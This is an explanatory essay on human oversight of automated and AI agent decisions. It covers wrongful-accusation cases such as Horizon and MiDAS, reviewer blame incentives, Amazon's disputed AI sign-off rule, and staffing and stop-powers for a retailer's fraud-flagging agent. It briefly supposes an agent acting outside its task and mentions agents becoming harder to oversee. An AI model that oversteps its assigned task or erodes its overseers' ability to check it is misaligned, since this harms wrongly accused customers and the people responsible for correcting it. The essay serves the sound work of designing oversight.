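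How often recipients miss cancellations is uncertain, even within Baltimore County. One armed response in thousands of cancelled alerts might mean that cancellations nearly always get through, or that recipients often miss them but ignore the alert anyway. The district could find out by counting how many recipients open each cancellation.

The cases could also give too favourable an impression, since people who pay a false debt without disputing it leave little trace. Three of the four organisations were public bodies and the fourth, the Post Office, was a government-owned company, so auditors, inspectors and members of parliament could demand their records. A retailer that wrongly accuses its customers of fraud faces much less scrutiny.

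We also can't establish what caused these four failures by studying them alone. Most organisations handle complaints one at a time and dislike admitting mistakes, but presumably most of them don't get hundreds of innocent people convicted. A proper test would compare these four with similar organisations that caught an error early, such as the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where workers often disregarded a faulty risk score. The causes below are therefore plausible explanations that fit the record.

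### Comparing the causes

| Possible cause | Horizon | MiDAS | Baltimore County | West Midlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accused had to prove the error | Yes, through a legal presumption | Yes, and allegedly silence counted against them | Police searched the students before finding out what the object was | The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban |
| Complaints handled one by one | Yes, for years | Yes, until the mass review | No | No, there was a single decision |
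| Reasons to deny error | Convictions and repayments rested on the data | The state collected repayments and penalties | A $2.6 million contract and possible lawsuits | The ban was already under attack |
| Corrections didn't spread | Known faults didn't stop the prosecutions | Successful appeals didn't stop the averaging | The cancellation didn't reach the officers | Correct Dutch figures didn't reach the report |

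Putting the burden of proof on the accused did the most harm where the organisation also held the evidence. Sub-postmasters couldn't inspect Horizon, and Michigan claimants who never saw the accusation couldn't answer it. Michigan's later practice was fairer because the agency had to produce weekly wage records or drop the case. This probably let some guilty people go, but the alternative was to punish innocent people for not having records.

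Handling complaints one by one can make a false accusation look reasonable. Suppose a company with thousands of branches catches ten dishonest managers in a normal year, then accuses 60 in the year after it installs new accounting software. An investigator who opens one file finds a shortfall and a manager who denies taking the money, as a guilty manager also would. The total suggests that about 50 of the 60 shortfalls may have another cause. If so, each accused manager has a five in six chance of being innocent, before considering the evidence in the file. Better detection might explain part of the rise, but the company should check that before it prosecutes. Organisations can miss a pattern of errors in the same way wherever few people appeal, as with the health insurers that reverse most of the refusals patients challenge.

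**Reasons to deny error** are easy to list, but it is hard to prove that they motivated anyone. The Post Office had the strongest reasons, because admitting that Horizon could show a false shortfall in one branch would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction. The Inquiry found that Post Office bosses should have known about the faults but "maintained the fiction" that the data was always accurate. In Birmingham, Cooke attributed the force's unbalanced public statements to carelessness and found no sign of malign intent in individual officers. If nobody is responsible for checking a false claim, an organisation can repeat it for months without anyone deciding to lie.

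In all four cases, somebody had the right information, but it didn't reach the people acting on the wrong information. The school system's reviewers had the authority, looked at the evidence and reversed the decision within two minutes. That is everything the law and the research require of an overseer, but it made no difference for the four students. An override is complete only when everyone who received the original output has acknowledged the correction or can no longer act on the old version. For the retailer, that includes the payment company, which has a copy of the fraud flag.

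The retailer also doesn't need proof before it suspends a doubtful rule. If three customers in a month say they kept part of their order, it should stop accusing people on the basis of parcel weight until someone has tested the rule.

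## Giving overseers the authority, time and incentive to disagree

Whether overseers use their power to disagree depends on how their employer assigns blame and whether they have time to find decisions they disagree with. The employee at the retailer who has to suspend the parcel-weight rule, for example, may expect trouble for doing it. If the rule was catching real fraudsters, her colleagues will remember that she switched it off, whereas few people will ever know if she leaves a faulty rule running.

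### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured how much cooling water was left, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse.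 But managers had ignored filters that kept clogging, and the designers had built a control room that gave the operators wrong information.

Passi and Singh warn that people who use AI agents are in a similar position. In the refund case, a log that contains only the team lead's name and "approved" would make her responsible for a comparison she may never have seen.

Elish is concerned with blame after an accident, but the prospect of blame probably also affects how people review. Let q be the team lead's estimate of the chance that an accusation is wrong, a the chance that she gets blamed for confirming a wrong one, and b the chance that she gets blamed for withdrawing a right one. If she only wants to avoid blame, she withdraws the accusation when:

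q × a > (1 − q) × b

or, rearranged:

q > b / (a + b)

Suppose appeals reveal one in four wrongful confirmations, while every refund paid to a fraudster shows up in the monthly losses. Then a is 0.25 and b is 1, so she withdraws an accusation only if she is more than 80% sure that it is wrong. Using the earlier figures of €200 of harm from a false accusation and €140 lost on a fraudulent refund, the retailer would want her to withdraw it above 41%. When she is between 41% and 80% sure, she protects herself by agreeing with the agent. This is consistent with Albright's suggestion that a recommendation shields judges from blame.

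Reviewing for show has a slightly different cause. If the company blames whoever signed, however carefully they checked, a real review protects the team lead no better than a fake one. She then has a reason to open every page, wait long enough to seem careful, and type "checked" without reviewing anything.

### Six measures for the organisation

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose several measures that don't depend on the overseer being alert at the time. The paper draws on research into automation and human-computer interaction, but doesn't test any of the measures on people who oversee agents. Two of its monitoring ideas are new: checking whether reviewers seek more evidence as the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing gets easier to skim as reviewers tire. Older research supports the six organisational measures below, though much of it comes from other kinds of work.

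Role separation means that the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the agent's output. A team lead with a bonus for low fraud losses lacks this separation, as did the Post Office when it prosecuted people over money it claimed for itself. Some of the best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial with 473 plants in which some auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and rechecked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of separation. Many of the old auditors were also lying, so the result may not carry over to a team lead who makes mistakes because they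 are tired. Separation also has drawbacks, since an independent reviewer needs a separate manager and may know less about the work.

Aligning incentives means replacing targets that discourage careful review, such as cases closed per hour, with rewards for good review. This raises a and lowers b in the formula above. The evidence is indirect. Pay by results may have encouraged professionals in the Italian and German hiring experiment to follow discriminatory advice. The retailer would close fewer cases per hour and would need audits or seeded errors to measure the quality of review.

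Attention fades when little happens, as Bainbridge noted, and enforced breaks protect it. EU aviation security rules normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuously viewing X-ray images, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. At that ratio, staff spend a third of their working time on something other than screening. Refund reviews are more varied, so the team lead could probably go longer between breaks.

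Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Unlike a break, it keeps people working, but it adds handovers and leaves each person less familiar with each job. There is little evidence that it improves the oversight of agents.

Regular practice without AI keeps up the skills that a reviewer needs to recognise a bad decision. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. When doctors there worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop, and it doesn't show that practice prevents the decline. Practising on real customers exposes them to an out-of-practice reviewer's mistakes, so the retailer could use old returns for which the correct decision is known.

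Overseers who record their own view before seeing the agent's answer don't use that answer as their starting point, and an auditor can later compare their view with the final decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, along with two other ways of making them think before accepting advice. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people disliked the designs that helped most. Recording a view first also takes longer, and a written opinion may be harder to abandon. Berger and colleagues' participants, who answered first, often resisted good advice. At the retailer, the team lead would only need to note what she thinks was in the box before the screen shows the word "fraud".

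### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as the plan unfolds. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust, and cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The distinction between judging a page and authorising an action is convincing. The recordings are early evidence about essay writing and are of little use for understanding how people check refunds.

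Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but will not solve the problem, contrary to what others expect, because an explanation helps only someone alert enough to question it and no interface can fix the fatigue of a long session. The Magentic-UI experiment supports their argument, because its improved display left people more confident when they were wrong.

A third group thinks that well-aligned agents won't need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this view relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on tired people's approvals could make agents harder to oversee. But a legal duty to provide oversight doesn't show that oversight does any good. A stronger version of the objection assumes only that agents err so rarely that review does more harm than good. In that case,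 the retailer should move its reviewers' time from approvals to audits and appeals.

### What the job is like

Organisations often give oversight to people who used to do the work themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists, all of whom had marked student work before. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

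Most reviewers started marking every answer again and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. Afterwards they asked for a clear description of their role, information about where the AI was weak, a task that mattered, and contact with colleagues. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers, which would also show reviewers that they were all seeing the same fault.

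What participants looked for affected how they felt about the work. One who looked for undeserved full marks felt bad about taking points away, while another who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed enjoyed the work more. The retailer could likewise tell its team lead to look for wrongly accused customers. This might make her too ready to withdraw accusations, so someone should watch for that.

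Two workshop groups removed the "accept" button for individual answers so that people wouldn't feel obliged to judge each one. This makes sense for marks that someone can correct later, but it would be a mistake for a fraud flag, which should have no effect until a person has decided. The workshops didn't measure how many errors people caught, and a marking system is simpler to oversee than an agent.

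### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says there is no such requirement, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

The reported rule followed four severe incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents dating back to at least the previous autumn. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was written.

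Amazon responded that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called reports of new approval requirements "false".

There is good evidence that Amazon added extra review for some important changes, although the seniority rule remains disputed. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day policy of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. GeekWire reports that the *Financial Times*' sources linked an earlier incident, a 13-hour interruption in Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions, but it also announced "mandatory peer review for production access", as The Stack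 reported.

No public figures show whether any of this reduced outages, or how much of senior engineers' time it took. In the wiki incident, a second reviewer who had been at Amazon longer might have known that the page was out of date. But experienced reviewers get tired too, and Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer thinks human review breaks down under repetition. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the months before the outages, so the remaining staff may have had less time to review each other's work.

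Amazon has since changed what it tells engineers about their role. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) stresses the outcome over the choice of tools. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes this as putting results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use. The new incentive is sensible because engineers judged on AI use have a reason not to question the AI, but neither source gives data on the effects of the change.

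Amazon's response also shows how hard it is to describe an incident without creating a crumple zone. It attributed the wiki incident to "user error", but added that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have. The second explanation is more useful, because the company can fix its systems. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, complained that Amazon was working harder to defend the reputation of AI than that of its engineers.

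### Stopping the line and reporting without blame

Toyota gives assembly workers a cord or button to call a team leader when they see a defect. The line stops only if the two of them can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation. The worker doesn't need proof, and most false alarms cause very little disruption.

In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a closed GM factory in Fremont, California, with Toyota's methods and many of the former workers. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reports 45 assembly defects per 100 cars there, the same as at a Toyota plant in Japan and about a third of the figure at a GM plant in Massachusetts. Workers at Fremont could pull a cord to stop the line if they saw a problem. Toyota also brought training, teamwork and greater job security, so nobody can tell how much the cord contributed to the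 low defect rate, and workers who feared for their jobs might not have pulled it.

Aviation has a system for reporting errors that nobody stopped in time. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to a regulator that could punish them, so NASA took it over the following year. NASA removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

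Protecting people who report errors leads to more reports. After Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting in 2001, its air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in a year, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. It is harder to show that reporting prevents accidents, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. Voluntary reports also can't show how common an error is.

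An organisation that uses agents needs both the cord and protected reporting. The team lead can pull the cord to stop an accusation that looks wrong today. If she realises that she confirmed a wrong one last week, protected reporting lets her admit it, so that someone can withdraw the accusation and look for others like it. As in aviation, the reports should go to someone who doesn't decide her pay.

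### How many reviewers the retailer needs

The retailer's agent handles 1,000 returns a day and flags 20 as suspected fraud. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to look up what the customer was returning and compare the weights, and in one case out of four also needs to make a 16-minute phone call. A proper review then takes ten minutes on average. The retailer also wants a blind second review of one case in ten, a proper hearing for each appeal, and a few returns a day that staff judge without the agent.

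| Task | Minutes each | Cases per day | Minutes per day | Cases if volume doubles | Minutes if volume doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review a suspicion | 10 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 400 |
| Blind second review | 10 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 40 |
| Hear an appeal | 30 | 1 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Judge a return without the agent | 6 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | | | 280 | | 530 |

The number of reviewers is the daily work divided by what one person can supply:

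reviewers = minutes of work per day / (minutes of review per shift × share of days worked)

The shop runs every day, and someone who works 220 days a year is there for 60% of them. If each person can review carefully for 240 minutes per shift, after breaks and other duties, the retailer needs 280 / (240 × 0.6), or about 1.9 people, to cover 280 minutes of review a day. Two people are just enough, with no allowance for illness, and the retailer needs at least two anyway so that nobody hears appeals against their own decisions.

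If volume doubles, the retailer needs 3.7 people, so it should hire two more. If it hires nobody, the two reviewers have 288 minutes a day between them. Appeals and practice take 90, which leaves 198 minutes for 44 first and second reviews, or 4.5 minutes each. The time per review falls by more than half because appeals have doubled too. Reviewers will probably cut phone calls first, although a call is often the only way to learn about a coat. If they keep spending ten minutes on each case, the queue grows by more than 20 customers a day.

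A manager might prefer to pay the extra 20 suspicious refunds without review. If 84% of the suspicions are right, as in the earlier example, this would cost about €2,350 a day, while two more reviewers at €45,000 a year each would cost about €250 a day.

The case for reviewers still depends on the agent's error rate. In the earlier test, the team lead's corrections were worth about €9,600 a month, while two reviewers cost €7,500. After the retailer fixes the weight comparison and the error rate falls to 5%, the same calculation gives only about €700. The retailer should then review fewer cases without cutting the time it spends on each one.

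### Who may override, who may stop the agent, and who settles a dispute

Passi and Singh make three recommendations to organisations that deploy agents. They base these on their fieldwork, not on a comparison of arrangements. The organisation should secure access to records and independent assessment before anything goes wrong, and its definition of an incident should include a right answer reached by a wrong method. It should provide oversight at several levels, with controls for individual users, escalation paths for teams and audits for the whole organisation. It should also decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest an output before anyone relies on it, and treat these tasks as part of those people's jobs.

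For the retailer, the powers could be divided like this:

| Power | Who has it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one accusation | Anyone in customer service | None; the team lead looks at it the same day |
| Withdraw an accusation | Team lead or appeals reviewer | A one-line reason, but no permission |
| Suspend the weight rule | Team lead or appeals reviewer | Several similar complaints, or one clear fault |
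| Revoke all the agent's access | Engineer on duty | The agent is acting outside its task, or a suspension hasn't worked |
| Restart the rule or the agent | Head of customer service and an engineer, together | A test on past cases, including the ones that caused the suspension |

Stopping the weight rule should be easier than restarting it. While the rule is off, the agent can go on paying ordinary refunds, and the 20 suspicious ones wait for a person. About three of those 20 customers are honest and get their money late. A mistaken restart could send the payment company new false accusations that the retailer can't fully take back.

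The manager responsible for fraud losses is the person most likely to object to suspending the rule, so that manager shouldn't settle the dispute. The head of complaints could settle it if neither refunds nor fraud losses affect their pay. They should hear both sides and give a written reason within one working day, and the rule should stay off until they decide. The same person can settle a dispute over a single accusation, with the flag unset and the account open in the meantime. The team lead should face no penalty if the decision goes against her. EU law already gives this protection to overseers on platforms such as Uber, and the retailer can write it into her contract.
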